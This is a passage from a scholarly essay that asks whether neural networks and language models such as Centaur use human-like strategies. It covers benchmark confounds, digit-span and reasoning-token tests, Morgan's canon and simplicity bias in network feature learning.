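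Their main objection is that such benchmarks do not control for confounds. Shape and texture usually go together in photographs, so a network that represents texture can predict responses that depend on shape. A controlled experiment changes one of them and compares the effects on people and networks, as in the experiments where moving one part of an object affected people's responses but not the networks'. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites a later example, in which researchers manipulated the images used in Brain-Score and found that the predictions depended largely on the backgrounds rather than the objects.

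Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept that some claims about deep neural networks (DNNs) were exaggerated and that networks still differ from people in important ways. But they say such differences reflect the networks available at the time. Earlier networks handled distorted images badly and relied more on texture than people do, but some newer ones match people on both measures. They also find it unsurprising that networks trained to recognise static photographs fail at other psychological tasks.

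Their reply also notes that, for many of these tasks, no traditional model that works on actual images succeeds either. A model that can process any image is easier to prove wrong, because researchers can test its predictions on images that its designers never considered. Wichmann and colleagues want models that both predict and explain, since they would not trust an explanation that makes no predictions. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), by Wichmann and Geirhos, calls networks promising but not yet adequate models of human object recognition, partly because researchers still lack reliable tools for turning them into explanations.

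James DiCarlo, Martin Schrimpf and others from the group behind Brain-Score also replied. They defended networks as the best current models of human vision and treated the ability to process images as an essential starting point. Drew Linsley and Thomas Serre argued for training networks on images closer to human experience. They also pointed out that networks that are better at recognising objects have recently tended to score worse on Brain-Score.

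Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, responded that they wanted researchers to keep improving neural networks while also developing other kinds of model, and had never proposed abandoning them. They consider the ability to process photographs an advantage but not a requirement. They cite JIM, a 1992 model that reproduces people's sensitivity to the relations between parts but could not be tested on a benchmark of photographs because it recognises only simple line drawings.

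They also rejected the idea that only benchmarks test predictions. A controlled experiment tests predictions too, but under conditions that distinguish between hypotheses. They thought the Brain-Score group had not addressed their concerns about confounds.

Bowers and colleagues have the stronger argument on the central point. A high benchmark score is weak evidence of a shared strategy if networks with different strategies would score about as well, and they note that networks with quite different designs and training do score similarly. Even the best current model may work differently from people. Wichmann and colleagues are right that future networks may do better, but that possibility can't support a claim about existing ones.

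A mismatch with human behaviour is evidence against a shared strategy only if a network with that strategy would probably have matched. Unfamiliar stimuli, such as line drawings, may cause a network to fail for other reasons. Controlled experiments sometimes find matches too. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge work on illusions in which people misjudge how glossy a surface is. Networks trained without labels reproduced these errors, while networks trained with labels did not. This match is more informative than high accuracy because an obvious alternative failed the same test.

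### Centaur and human choices

The same question arises about language models of human thinking and decision-making. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. They built a dataset, Psych-101, by transcribing 160 experiments into text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further on this text to predict each human response, keeping the original weights fixed and adjusting only a set of added weights, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals.

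Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants for testing. They measured prediction by the average negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and specialised cognitive models 0.56 on average. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the human choice. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

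Centaur also did well on experiments that differed from those in its training data. One was a new version of the two-step task. A first choice in this task usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and a second choice made there may bring a reward. Psych-101 included versions about spaceships, while the new version was about magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51 (lower is better), compared with 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a cognitive model.

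The two-step task can also distinguish strategies. Suppose a person's first choice leads somewhere it rarely leads, and they find a reward there. Someone who just repeats rewarded actions, a strategy called model-free learning, will make the same first choice again. Someone who plans with a model of the task will switch to the choice that usually leads to that place. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur perform the task based on its own earlier choices instead of a person's, its simulated participants showed both patterns and mixtures of them, as people did. The researchers regard such simulation as a much stronger test than predicting the next response in a human record.

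These results are impressive as predictions but weaker as evidence of a shared strategy. Centaur was trained to match people, so a close match was likely whatever steps it used. Testing it on new participants in the same experiments is like testing a network on more ordinary photographs. The two patterns in the two-step task were also in the training data, and a model could reproduce them without planning. The new domains are a better test because training could not supply the answers directly, but predicting better than Llama does not show which strategy Centaur uses.

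### The digit-span test

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody had tested Centaur severely, that it lacks basic limits of human cognition, and that successful prediction would not by itself explain anything. To show the problem, they changed the experiments instead of having Centaur predict more responses to existing ones.

One test was digit span, in which a person hears or sees a list of digits and repeats it. People can usually recall about seven. In a comment on Mayo's article, Bowers reports that Centaur could often recall 256 correctly. In a reaction-time task, it could also respond accurately with a stated reaction time of one millisecond, or any other time the researchers requested.

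A system with human short-term memory would have almost no chance of recalling 256 digits, so Centaur's recall of them is strong evidence that it does not remember digits as people do. The likely reason is that a language model can draw on all the text it has received, not just a few items. The test is less informative about tasks that require little memory, where Centaur's strategy might still resemble people's.

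In the same comment, Bowers quotes a letter from an editor at *Nature*, who rejected the critics' commentary partly because "the authors have acknowledged that Centaur is not a theory". The editor added that nobody should expect the model to reproduce human behaviour in extreme situations. Bowers replies that it is not extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a limited short-term memory.

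The published paper is consistent with the first part of this answer, since Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step. They also show how a model that predicts people well can be useful without sharing their strategy. In an experiment on choosing between products, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple rule did not. They used these choices to find a better rule, which fitted people as well as Centaur did. Centaur only helped them see where the old rule failed, and the explanation of people's choices came from the new rule.

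### Matching Centaur without the extra training

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* calls the assumption that accurate prediction implies a shared strategy the "ascription fallacy". It tests whether systems that weren't trained on human choices can predict people about as well as Centaur. In the test, five general-purpose language models could look up information about the rewards in the two-step task when answering.

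The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51 and better than the published scores for Llama and the cognitive model. If this comparison is fair, a score near Centaur's does not require anything that Centaur learned from Psych-101.

The comparison between the new systems and Centaur may be unfair. The new systems' scores came from repeated sampling, while Centaur's came directly from its output probabilities. More seriously, the new systems could look up the reward on the current trial, which a participant learns only after choosing. Without that information, two of the systems' scores worsened to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing between two options. This result removes most of the support for the claim that these systems predict people as well as Centaur does.

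The same work also scores Centaur's cognitive plausibility from 0 to 1. The score combines its structure, the range of tasks it can perform and its match with human behaviour:

plausibility = 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 ≈ 0.42

Centaur's value for structure is low because it meets only one of four requirements taken from theories of human learning. It keeps information available between a choice and its outcome, but it doesn't have a human limit on memory or change its weights after each reward. According to the paper, it also doesn't explicitly combine the probability of reaching each place with the value of being there.

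In this calculation, a close match in behaviour cannot make up for a different mechanism, but this follows from the chosen weights. The result also depends on the theories used as the standard. The judgment about planning is based on Centaur's general design, but a network might perform an equivalent computation without a separate component for it.

### Thinking time and reasoning tokens

A match that nobody trained the model to produce would be stronger evidence of similarity. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) looked for such a match in reasoning models, which write out intermediate text before they answer. They compared the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in this text with the time people took on the same problems. They counted tokens instead of measuring the model's running time because running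 time depends heavily on hardware, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains.

The problems came from seven tasks. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between the number of tokens and human response times averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across the seven task averages. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, while puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most.

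The model's developers had not trained it to imitate human response times, so this match is more informative than one of Centaur's. But many different procedures take more steps on harder problems, so a correlation of 0.97 across seven averages may reflect little more than grid puzzles being harder than sums.

Marin Dujmović made a related objection in 2026, arguing that similar patterns of performance do not show that two systems share a mechanism. In his example, a bird and a car both take longer to cover a longer distance, but the bird flaps its wings and the car burns fuel. De Varda and colleagues replied that the similarity is robust and needs explaining, and that they place it at a rational level rather than an algorithmic one. On that reading, people and models both spend more effort on problems that demand it, but they may follow different steps. This claim is reasonable but weaker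 than the claim that they share a strategy.

Vankov and colleagues tested the link between tokens and reasoning by changing the length of the text that another model, gpt-oss-120b, produced. In five of six tasks, this had little effect on accuracy, even when they removed the text altogether. The model also produced similar numbers of tokens for 12 sums with one-digit and two-digit numbers, while people took longer on the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that reasoning models write more on hard problems because their training data paired such problems with longer demonstrations.

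Their experiment weakens the assumption that more tokens mean more necessary work. It does not rule out that the model's reasoning is similar to a human's, since a person who already knows the answer to a sum would not improve with extra time either.

### Varying the reasoning effort

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (May 2026), Hu and Wang asked whether the correlation with human response times changes with a model's reasoning effort. They tested two sizes of the same model, with 20 billion and 120 billion weights, on six of the tasks. Each can be set to low, medium or high effort.

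The correlations hardly changed between the three effort settings. Across tasks, they were 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892. Hu and Wang conclude that the models learn during training how much to write for each kind of problem, and that the effort setting only limits the total.

However, the effort setting had little effect on how much the models wrote. For arithmetic, the average length was almost the same at high and low effort. The correlation between length and response time could hardly change if the lengths did not, so its stability is weak evidence that the similarity is robust. The statistical tests were also inconclusive. The Bayes factors for a change against no change were between 0.41 and 0.43, so the data were only about 2.4 times as probable if effort made no difference as if it did.

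The arithmetic results are more informative. Hu and Wang compared easier kinds of sums with harder ones, such as sums without carrying and sums with it. The models wrote more for the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. This can be compatible with Vankov and colleagues' result, despite the apparent conflict, because a consistent difference can still be small. The larger model also wrote significantly more when sums in digits required carrying. Carrying also slowed people down significantly when sums were in digits, but not when they were written as words.

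This makes it less likely that the models simply write long answers to everything. Hu and Wang also report a result that is harder to explain by copied demonstrations. Smaller models trained to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones still wrote at length, but their average correlation with human response times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

Neither result identifies the steps. Most ways of adding take longer with more numbers or more digits, so many rival procedures predict these results about equally well. A better test would use sums for which the procedures make opposite predictions. Someone who adds by carrying should find 17 + 4 harder than 20 + 9, because only the first sum requires a carry. Someone who counts up from the larger number should find 20 + 9 harder, because it takes nine steps instead of four.

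## Should the simplest explanation of a network's behaviour be preferred?

Carrying and counting up predict opposite results for some sums, but researchers can't always find a test that distinguishes two strategies this way. If both strategies fit everything a network has done, researchers often choose the simpler one. Psychologists who study animals have argued about this choice for more than a century, mostly when discussing a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894.

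### Morgan's canon

Morgan objected to the way his contemporaries explained clever behaviour in animals. A dog that opens a gate by lifting the latch might have hit on the movement by accident and repeated it because the gate opened, even if it seems to understand how latches work. Morgan's rule, which later writers called his canon, was that "in no case may we interpret an action" by appeal to a "higher psychical faculty" if we can explain it by one "which stands lower in the psychological scale". For the dog, reason is the higher faculty and trial-and-error learning the lower one.

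Many scientists have treated the canon as a form of Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, argues that this may be the opposite of what Morgan meant. Morgan thought that crediting an animal with reason often seemed the simpler explanation of its behaviour, and that people adopted it because it was simpler. He wrote, "Surely the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", and compared their reasoning to explaining the canyon of the Colorado by an earthquake, when a river had worn away the rock over long ages.

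Morgan argued that higher faculties evolved from lower ones, so a species might have the lower without the higher, and we should not assume the higher until we have good evidence for it. He considered the objection that we credit our neighbours with higher motives even when lower ones would explain what they do, so we should be able to do the same for animals. He replied that we already know people to be capable of both. In 1903 he added that the canon does not exclude a higher process if we have independent evidence that the animal is capable of it, an exception quoted in *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists*.

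### What makes an explanation simpler?

Later readers have interpreted the canon in several ways, and these interpretations can lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. Suppose a chimpanzee hides food from a rival. It might understand what the rival can see, or it might have learned several rules about how to behave when a rival is nearby.

| Reading of the canon | Conclusion about the chimpanzee |
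|---|---|
| Prefer the fewest mental processes | Could favour understanding, if it replaces many separate rules |
| Prefer the fewest evolutionary changes | Could favour understanding, if people and chimpanzees inherited it from a common ancestor |
| Prefer the process lowest in a hierarchy | Favours the learned rules |
| Guard against anthropomorphism | Does not credit the chimpanzee with understanding until researchers have ruled out the learned rules |

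In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, the philosopher Sober (2018) points out that researchers have used simplicity to support both sides of the debate over whether chimpanzees form beliefs about the minds of others. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call argued that chimpanzees do, because this one hypothesis unifies many observations. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that positing such beliefs is unnecessary, because links between situations and behaviour already explain the observations.

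In *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, Voudouris (2026) finds that the available definitions of cognitive simplicity contradict one another. He thinks simplicity can help researchers invent hypotheses but should play no part in choosing between them.

### Shared ancestry and the chimpanzee

The argument from evolution can make the richer psychology the simpler hypothesis. Suppose that people and chimpanzees behave similarly, and people do so by understanding what others can see. If both species inherited this ability from a common ancestor, it had to evolve only once, but if chimpanzees produce the behaviour another way, two mechanisms had to evolve separately. Biologists call this way of counting changes cladistic parsimony.

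The primatologist Frans de Waal concluded that the human-like hypothesis is also more probable. Sober accepts the count but doubts the conclusion. In his view, people having an ability only raises the probability that chimpanzees have it too. A rise from 10% to 30%, for example, would still leave the hypothesis more likely false than true. Whether one shared cause explains a similarity better than two separate causes depends on other facts, such as how easily a species gains or loses the ability.

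Sober also describes how an experiment can replace the appeal to simplicity. Suppose a chimpanzee facing a rival hides visual information on half of all occasions and hides sounds on half of all occasions. The two responses will occur together half the time if a single belief about the rival always produces both, but only a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5) if each has its own independent link to the situation. Observing only one of the responses, however many times, would not distinguish between these hypotheses.

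Researchers could apply this idea by testing a network on both naming objects and judging their similarity. If the network uses one representation of shape for both tasks, it should tend to fail at both on the same images. The researchers would have to control for image difficulty, though.

The argument from ancestry does not apply to comparisons between people and networks, because they have no common ancestor. However, two networks trained on the same photographs share a cause of their behaviour, so finding a shortcut in one makes it more likely that the other has learned it too.

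### Fitzpatrick's case against the canon

In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick argues that psychologists should drop the canon altogether. He distinguishes four versions of it and proposes a replacement he calls Evidentialism.

| Principle | What to do when a higher and a lower explanation both fit |
|---|---|
| Prohibitive canon | Reject any explanation that involves mental states |
| Conservative canon | Accept the lower explanation |
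| Restraining canon | Do not accept the higher explanation |
| Cautionary canon | Remember how often researchers have been too quick to accept higher explanations |
| Evidentialism | Accept neither until the evidence favours one |

Fitzpatrick's main target is the conservative version, which accepts the lower explanation by default when the evidence does not settle the matter. Staying neutral is enough to avoid crediting animals with too much, and accepting the lower explanation by default makes it more likely that we credit them with too little. He notes that many twentieth-century psychologists assumed, without direct evidence, that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour.

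Fitzpatrick gives the example of Karl von Frisch, who spent decades establishing that honeybees tell one another about food by dancing. A lower explanation, that bees follow the scent of returning foragers, was available throughout. He suspects that von Frisch would have missed the dance language if he had accepted that explanation at the start. This is not a strong objection to Morgan's canon, because scientists can investigate a hypothesis without accepting it. Von Frisch could have followed the canon in his conclusions and still run the same experiments.

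Fitzpatrick objects that the restraining canon puts the burden of proof on only one side. A researcher who claims that a bee communicates must rule out scent, while one who claims that it merely follows scent need not rule out communication. This is a good reason to prefer Evidentialism, although anyone making the higher claim should do the same thing under either principle.

Defenders of the canon reply that lower processes are more common in nature and so more probable in any given animal. Fitzpatrick agrees that this can be a good argument in particular cases. A fruit fly's tiny brain probably cannot support thoughts about its own thoughts. But the argument is much weaker for a close relative of humans, so it can't justify a general preference for lower explanations.

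Most psychologists in the field have kept Morgan's canon. Farrar, Ostojić and colleagues (2021) reported in *The hidden side of animal cognition research* that over 70% of 210 researchers endorsed it, many with caveats. Only about a fifth of those invited took part, and the question quoted the 1903 wording without Morgan's exception for independent evidence. Voudouris and colleagues (2025) surveyed over 200 comparative psychologists about the canon, and the respondents did not seem to see it as a rule for preferring explanations based on simple associations to cognitive ones. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an editorial in the same journal issue, concludes that researchers still value the canon but use it more flexibly than in the past. The editorial also calls the survey the first empirical insight into what the canon means to scientists today, so its comparison with the past can't rest on earlier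 surveys of the same kind.

### A canon for machine learning

Geirhos and colleagues adapted Morgan's canon to neural networks in 2020. Their rule is never to attribute a behaviour to a high-level ability if it "can be adequately explained by shortcut learning". They rank picking up a simple correlation as a low-level ability and understanding a scene as a much higher one.

One example is BERT, a language model that seemed to follow written arguments. It could do better than chance at finding the right line of argument just by detecting words such as "not". When researchers removed such cues from the test, its performance fell to chance.

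The rule is harder to apply to a network whose answers match the shape in nearly every cue-conflict image, since it may still use only small contours, which seems the lower explanation. Caution was justified for the ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, because this kind of training raised the shape bias but hardly improved performance on the visual anagrams.

Before the anagram test, the same reasoning would have applied to DINOv2, since small features could have explained its success on ordinary photographs. But DINOv2 solved most of the anagram pairs, and it needed information from beyond each patch's nearest neighbours to do so. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the conservative canon that DINOv2 recognised only very small features, though withholding judgement on whether it used global shape would have been reasonable.

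A sceptic can also suggest a lower-level explanation for DINOv2's success on the anagrams: the network might combine two or three neighbouring pieces without representing the whole animal. After another test, the sceptic might think of a different explanation. If a shortcut explanation is "adequate" as soon as someone can imagine it, we could never credit a network with a high-level ability. Fitzpatrick calls it "armchair denialism" when researchers accept an imagined explanation of this kind for an animal's behaviour.

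Geirhos and colleagues' own advice on baselines suggests a better standard: a shortcut explanation is adequate only if a system known to use the shortcut gets similar results. They recommend testing a system that cannot use the intended features, to see whether it does surprisingly well. Some researchers, for instance, have had systems answer questions about a film without showing them the film. BagNets are a similar baseline for images. They use only small patches, which are enough for most ImageNet photographs but not for the anagrams. Even when the results are similar, the network under test may not use the shortcut, because the baseline shows only that the shortcut would work.

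### An inflated picture of people

A researcher who guards only against overestimating networks may judge them by a standard that people don't meet. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, calls this bias anthropofabulation. Researchers with this bias define an ability in human terms and exaggerate how well people perform, often because they rely on introspection.

One of Buckner's cases concerns the common criticism that networks need millions of examples while a child can learn from one. This criticism treats an infant's ten minutes of play with a new toy as one example. But human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 separate images per second, so ten minutes provide 6,000 to 7,200 views. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming. Buckner concludes that it might be fair to count tens of thousands of examples.

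This calculation removes the contrast between one example and millions, but it does not show that networks learn as efficiently as children. Thousands of views of one toy are much less varied than thousands of photographs of different objects. If we count the infant's replays, we should also count each of a network's passes through its training images.

Another of Buckner's cases is more directly about strategy. Researchers can create "rubbish images", which look meaningless to people but which networks confidently assign to a category. Part of the reason networks seemed to see these images in an alien way was the task. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas people could dismiss the images as meaningless. When Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone made people choose from a list too, the participants could predict the networks' labels with high accuracy.

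The same bias can affect tests of shape. People were hardly less accurate when Burgert and colleagues shuffled large patches of photographs. A researcher who assumes that people always rely on an object's overall arrangement will nevertheless count a network that doesn't rely on it as unlike human vision. *Language Models as Models of Language (2024)* describes a similar risk in tests of grammar, where researchers may expect near-perfect accuracy from a model but excuse people's mistakes as slips.

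### When failure does not show inability

Excusing a mistake as a slip relies on a distinction between a system's competence (its underlying capacity) and its performance (what it does on a particular occasion). A student may fail an exam out of nervousness despite knowing the answers, or pass only by cheating. Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. He calls for "species-fair" comparisons to determine whether a machine's failure reflects a real difference in capacity or something more superficial.

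Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, note that researchers mostly apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models in one direction, doubting that success shows competence but readily taking failure as evidence that it is missing. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake auxiliary oversight, because researchers who make it overlook other demands of the task that might have caused the failure.

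Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with clauses inside clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences, so the earlier failure reflected a lack of preparation for the task.

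Test conditions can also affect conclusions about strategy. A network may fail on line drawings, for example, only because the style is unfamiliar. However, without a test, the claim that a network might succeed under better conditions can be as empty as the claim that it uses a shortcut. Lampinen's result is convincing because he changed the conditions and the models succeeded.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a machine's ability because it works in an unfamiliar way. If a language model adds numbers by a general procedure that differs from the one people use, it is still competent at addition, because the procedure works for new numbers, whereas a table of memorised sums would not.

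Their argument separates whether a network is competent from whether it shares the human strategy, two questions that are easy to confuse. A network with its own general method of adding is competent, but it does not share the human strategy. Someone who points this out is a chauvinist only if they also conclude that the network can't really add. Similarly, a network might recognise animals reliably in all conditions without using shape as people do.

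### The costs of being wrong

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes describes two opposite faults in research on animals. "Association-blindness" is a failure to consider that simple learning might explain complex behaviour, while "simple-mindedness" is the assumption that such explanations are automatically better. With neural networks, the first fault might lead a hospital to trust a network that seems to recognise pneumonia but really recognises which hospital a scan came from. The second might lead a safety evaluator to conclude wrongly from a failed test that a system lacks a dangerous ability.

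Which error is worse depends on the decision. Let p be the probability that a network has the ability in question, a the cost of relying on the ability if the network lacks it, and b the cost of not relying on it if the network has it. Relying on it has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × a is less than p × b, which means:

p > a / (a + b)

If trusting a bad pneumonia network is 19 times as bad as leaving a good one unused, the hospital should use the network only if p is above 19/20, or 95%. A laboratory deciding whether to spend a week testing for the ability might consider missing a real discovery four times as bad as wasting the week. It should then run the test if p is above 1/5, or 20%. A probability of 50% would therefore justify the test but not the medical use.

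A strict standard can therefore be sensible without making the lower explanation more likely to be true. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* argues that a scientific community gains most when its members hold competing principles biased in opposite directions, so individual researchers have reason to follow their own hunches.

### Simplicity as a claim about prior odds

If two strategies predict a network's behaviour equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the behaviour doesn't change the odds between them. The simpler strategy is then more probable only if it was more probable before the behaviour was observed.

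Sober doubts that simpler theories generally start out more probable, and sees better justifications for simplicity elsewhere. In some cases, a simpler theory makes the evidence more probable, but this can't help us choose between two strategies that fit the network's behaviour equally well. In statistics, a model with fewer adjustable parameters may predict new data better. That is a reason to use the model for prediction, but it doesn't show that the network works the way the model describes.

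He allows one exception. By the rules of probability, adding something to a claim can never make it more probable, so "the network uses small contours" is at least as probable as "the network uses small contours and their arrangement". But this supports only what Sober calls the razor of silence, which is to say nothing about the arrangement, and not the razor of denial, which is to say that the network ignores it.

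Suppose there is a 50% chance that a network uses both small contours and their arrangement, and a 40% chance that it uses the contours but not their arrangement. The safest claim is that it uses the contours, which has a 90% chance of being true because it holds in both cases. But the network is more likely to use both than to use the contours without their arrangement, even though the latter network would be simpler.

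Evidence for the prior odds has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of similar networks. For example, if eight out of ten similar networks used only local features, the odds for a new one would start at 4 to 1 in favour of a local strategy. A result ten times as probable under a global strategy as under a local one would change the odds to 10 to 4 in favour of the global strategy, a probability of about 71%.

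The anagram results show why the comparison group matters. SigLIP solved far more of the pairs than an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, so a local strategy is a better first guess for a new network similar to the ResNet-50 than for one similar to SigLIP. Morgan's reply about our neighbours also assumes that what we know about others of a kind should affect what we expect of the next one.

Published collections of shortcuts, such as the one by Geirhos and colleagues, are a poor source for these odds. They show that shortcuts occur in many areas, but the cases were chosen because the networks had failed. To estimate how common shortcuts are, researchers would also need to know how many networks had passed equally demanding tests. They would also have to decide which networks are similar enough to count, since a strategy that is simple for one architecture may not be simple for another.

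## Does "simplest" mean the same thing for different architectures?

The network that sorted stars from moons by location used a shortcut that a CNN's design would have prevented, so the easiest rule depended on the network as well as the images. This makes it hard to rank explanations of a network's behaviour from simple to complex, and the usual readings of Morgan's canon do not solve the problem.

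### No common ancestor to count from

Counting evolutionary changes can favour a human-like explanation of a chimpanzee's behaviour, but not of a network's, because networks share no ancestor with people. If a network recognises animals by shape, as people do, that strategy arose twice, once in people and once in training. If the network uses texture instead, each strategy arose once, so the total is still two and the count favours neither explanation.

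Some networks do descend from others. Centaur began with Llama's weights, and many VLMs take their vision encoder from CLIP. If an encoder relies on small contours, a VLM built on it probably does too, unless further training has changed this. Ancestry can therefore help us infer a network's strategy from that of a related network, but not from that of people.

### Learning people's answers without their steps

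Similarities between people and networks can still have a common cause, because people produce much of the training data by labelling photographs, writing captions and writing the text that language models learn from. But unlike genes inherited from an ancestor, which help to build a mechanism, training data mostly pass on the behaviour that people's mechanisms produced.

For example, people tend to say a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, perhaps because they compare each with other birds. A language model could give the same answer because writers mention robins more often when they discuss birds. The human judgments would then help to explain the model's answer, even though the model did not follow the same steps. Shah and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour can reflect the demographic and cultural biases of its training data.

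Text sometimes records the steps behind an answer too, as when a textbook works through a sum by carrying digits. A model might learn this procedure, so training on human data does not rule out a shared strategy. As with Centaur, though, such training makes matching answers weaker evidence of one. Researchers could test the typicality judgments with invented animals, described feature by feature, since nobody has written about how typical they are.

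### Easy for which learner?

Counting mental processes is not a good measure of a strategy's simplicity either. ResNet-50 performs the same number of multiplications and additions on every image of a given size, whether its weights favour texture or shape. The number of steps in a verbal description of a strategy would depend on how finely the description divides the strategy.

The remaining reading ranks processes from lower to higher. The entry on Morgan's canon in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (OECS) suggests applying the canon only where researchers have evidence that a species has the simpler capacity. Many animals meet this condition for learning by association, which occurs in nearly all vertebrates and some invertebrates, such as honeybees and cuttlefish. The equivalent evidence for a network would be that similar networks readily learn the simpler strategy.

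The simplest strategy might differ between a CNN and a vision transformer (ViT), partly because a CNN's reach grows only with depth. In a CNN with 3 × 3 filters that never shrinks the image, each layer widens the area a unit can draw on by two pixels, so after L layers the area is 2L + 1 pixels wide. Two points 100 pixels apart can affect the same unit only after 50 layers, whereas a ViT can relate them in its first layer. Real CNNs need fewer layers because they shrink the image along the way. The drawback of the transformer's wider reach is that it needs huge amounts of training data to learn well, according to *Can Attention Enable MLPs To Catch Up With CNNs?* (2021).

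A CNN can learn global features as easily as local ones in some tasks, even though its filters are small. Hermann and colleagues used pictures of a large letter drawn with many small copies of another letter, so that the "shape" and the "texture" were both letters and differed only in size. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and training to learn the large letter. Researchers therefore have to measure which features are easy for a network to learn.

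### When two features predict the same label

One way to measure this is to train a network on images in which several features predict the label, then find out which it uses. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) drew ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. In some training sets, two features predicted the label perfectly; every triangle might be red, for example. They tested how well a linear classifier could read each feature from the upper layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50.

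Colour was easier to read than shape when those two competed, and shape was easier to read than texture. The same order held before training. The networks therefore favoured shape over texture on these images, whereas ImageNet-trained CNNs do the opposite on the cue-conflict images. The measurements do not directly show which feature determined the networks' answers, but they suggest that texture is not always simpler than shape for CNNs.

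Hermann and Lampinen recommend examining untrained networks to predict, with little computation, which features training will favour. Even two CNNs can differ before training. In the pictures of letters made of letters, a classifier could identify either letter with over 60% accuracy from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, but with only about 25% accuracy from an untrained ResNet-50 (chance was 4.3%).

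A network can also rely more on an easy feature than on a harder, more reliable one. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a five-layer fully connected network strings of 32 binary digits. One half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single layer could extract. The other half contained a harder feature, which depended on how the digits combined. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the harder one matched it 90% of the time.

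*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the categories as well as the feature allows. One piece is enough if all negative examples have values below zero and all positive ones above it, but the boundary needs four if the two categories alternate in five bands.

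Researchers trained a fully connected network on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the network's ability to separate the categories to chance, but scrambling all 249 complex ones had no effect on it. In another test, the simple feature predicted only 95% of the labels, while each complex one predicted all of them. The networks still used the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy, although they reached 100% when the researchers removed that feature.

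The same thing happened with images. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, always a zero above a car and a one above a truck. Four different CNNs relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when it couldn't use the digit.

These experiments show how strong the preference for an easy feature can be, but they depend on artificial combinations. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers use such data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, it is unclear where one feature ends and the next begins, let alone how many straight pieces each would need.

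### Do architectures agree on what is simple?

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues thought that "simplest" means largely the same thing for different architectures. Fully connected networks, CNNs and a network designed for sequences all used the simplest feature in the artificial data, and nearly the same small change to the input caused errors in all three.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) found similar agreement in a test that included a ViT. In the training images, the colour, shape, size and orientation of simple objects all predicted the label equally well. The test images combined these features in every possible way, as in a cue-conflict experiment with four cues. With three labels, a network that always follows colour scores 100% when colour determines the correct answer and 33% when another feature does.

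The ViT and a fully connected network behaved almost exactly like this. A 20-layer ResNet also strongly preferred colour but made some use of size, shape and orientation. With photographs of faces, all three networks used ethnicity more than gender, and gender more than age. Scimeca and colleagues concluded that the preference depends on the cues rather than the architecture. They attribute the preference to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a cue's shortest description, and report that their estimates of it correlated well with the networks' preferences.

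The agreement on colour is good evidence against every architecture having a completely different ranking. But colour is an easy case because almost any pixel of a coloured object reveals it, so neither an architecture that links distant points nor one that concentrates on small areas has a particular advantage. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about cues that should be easier for one of these architectures than for the other.

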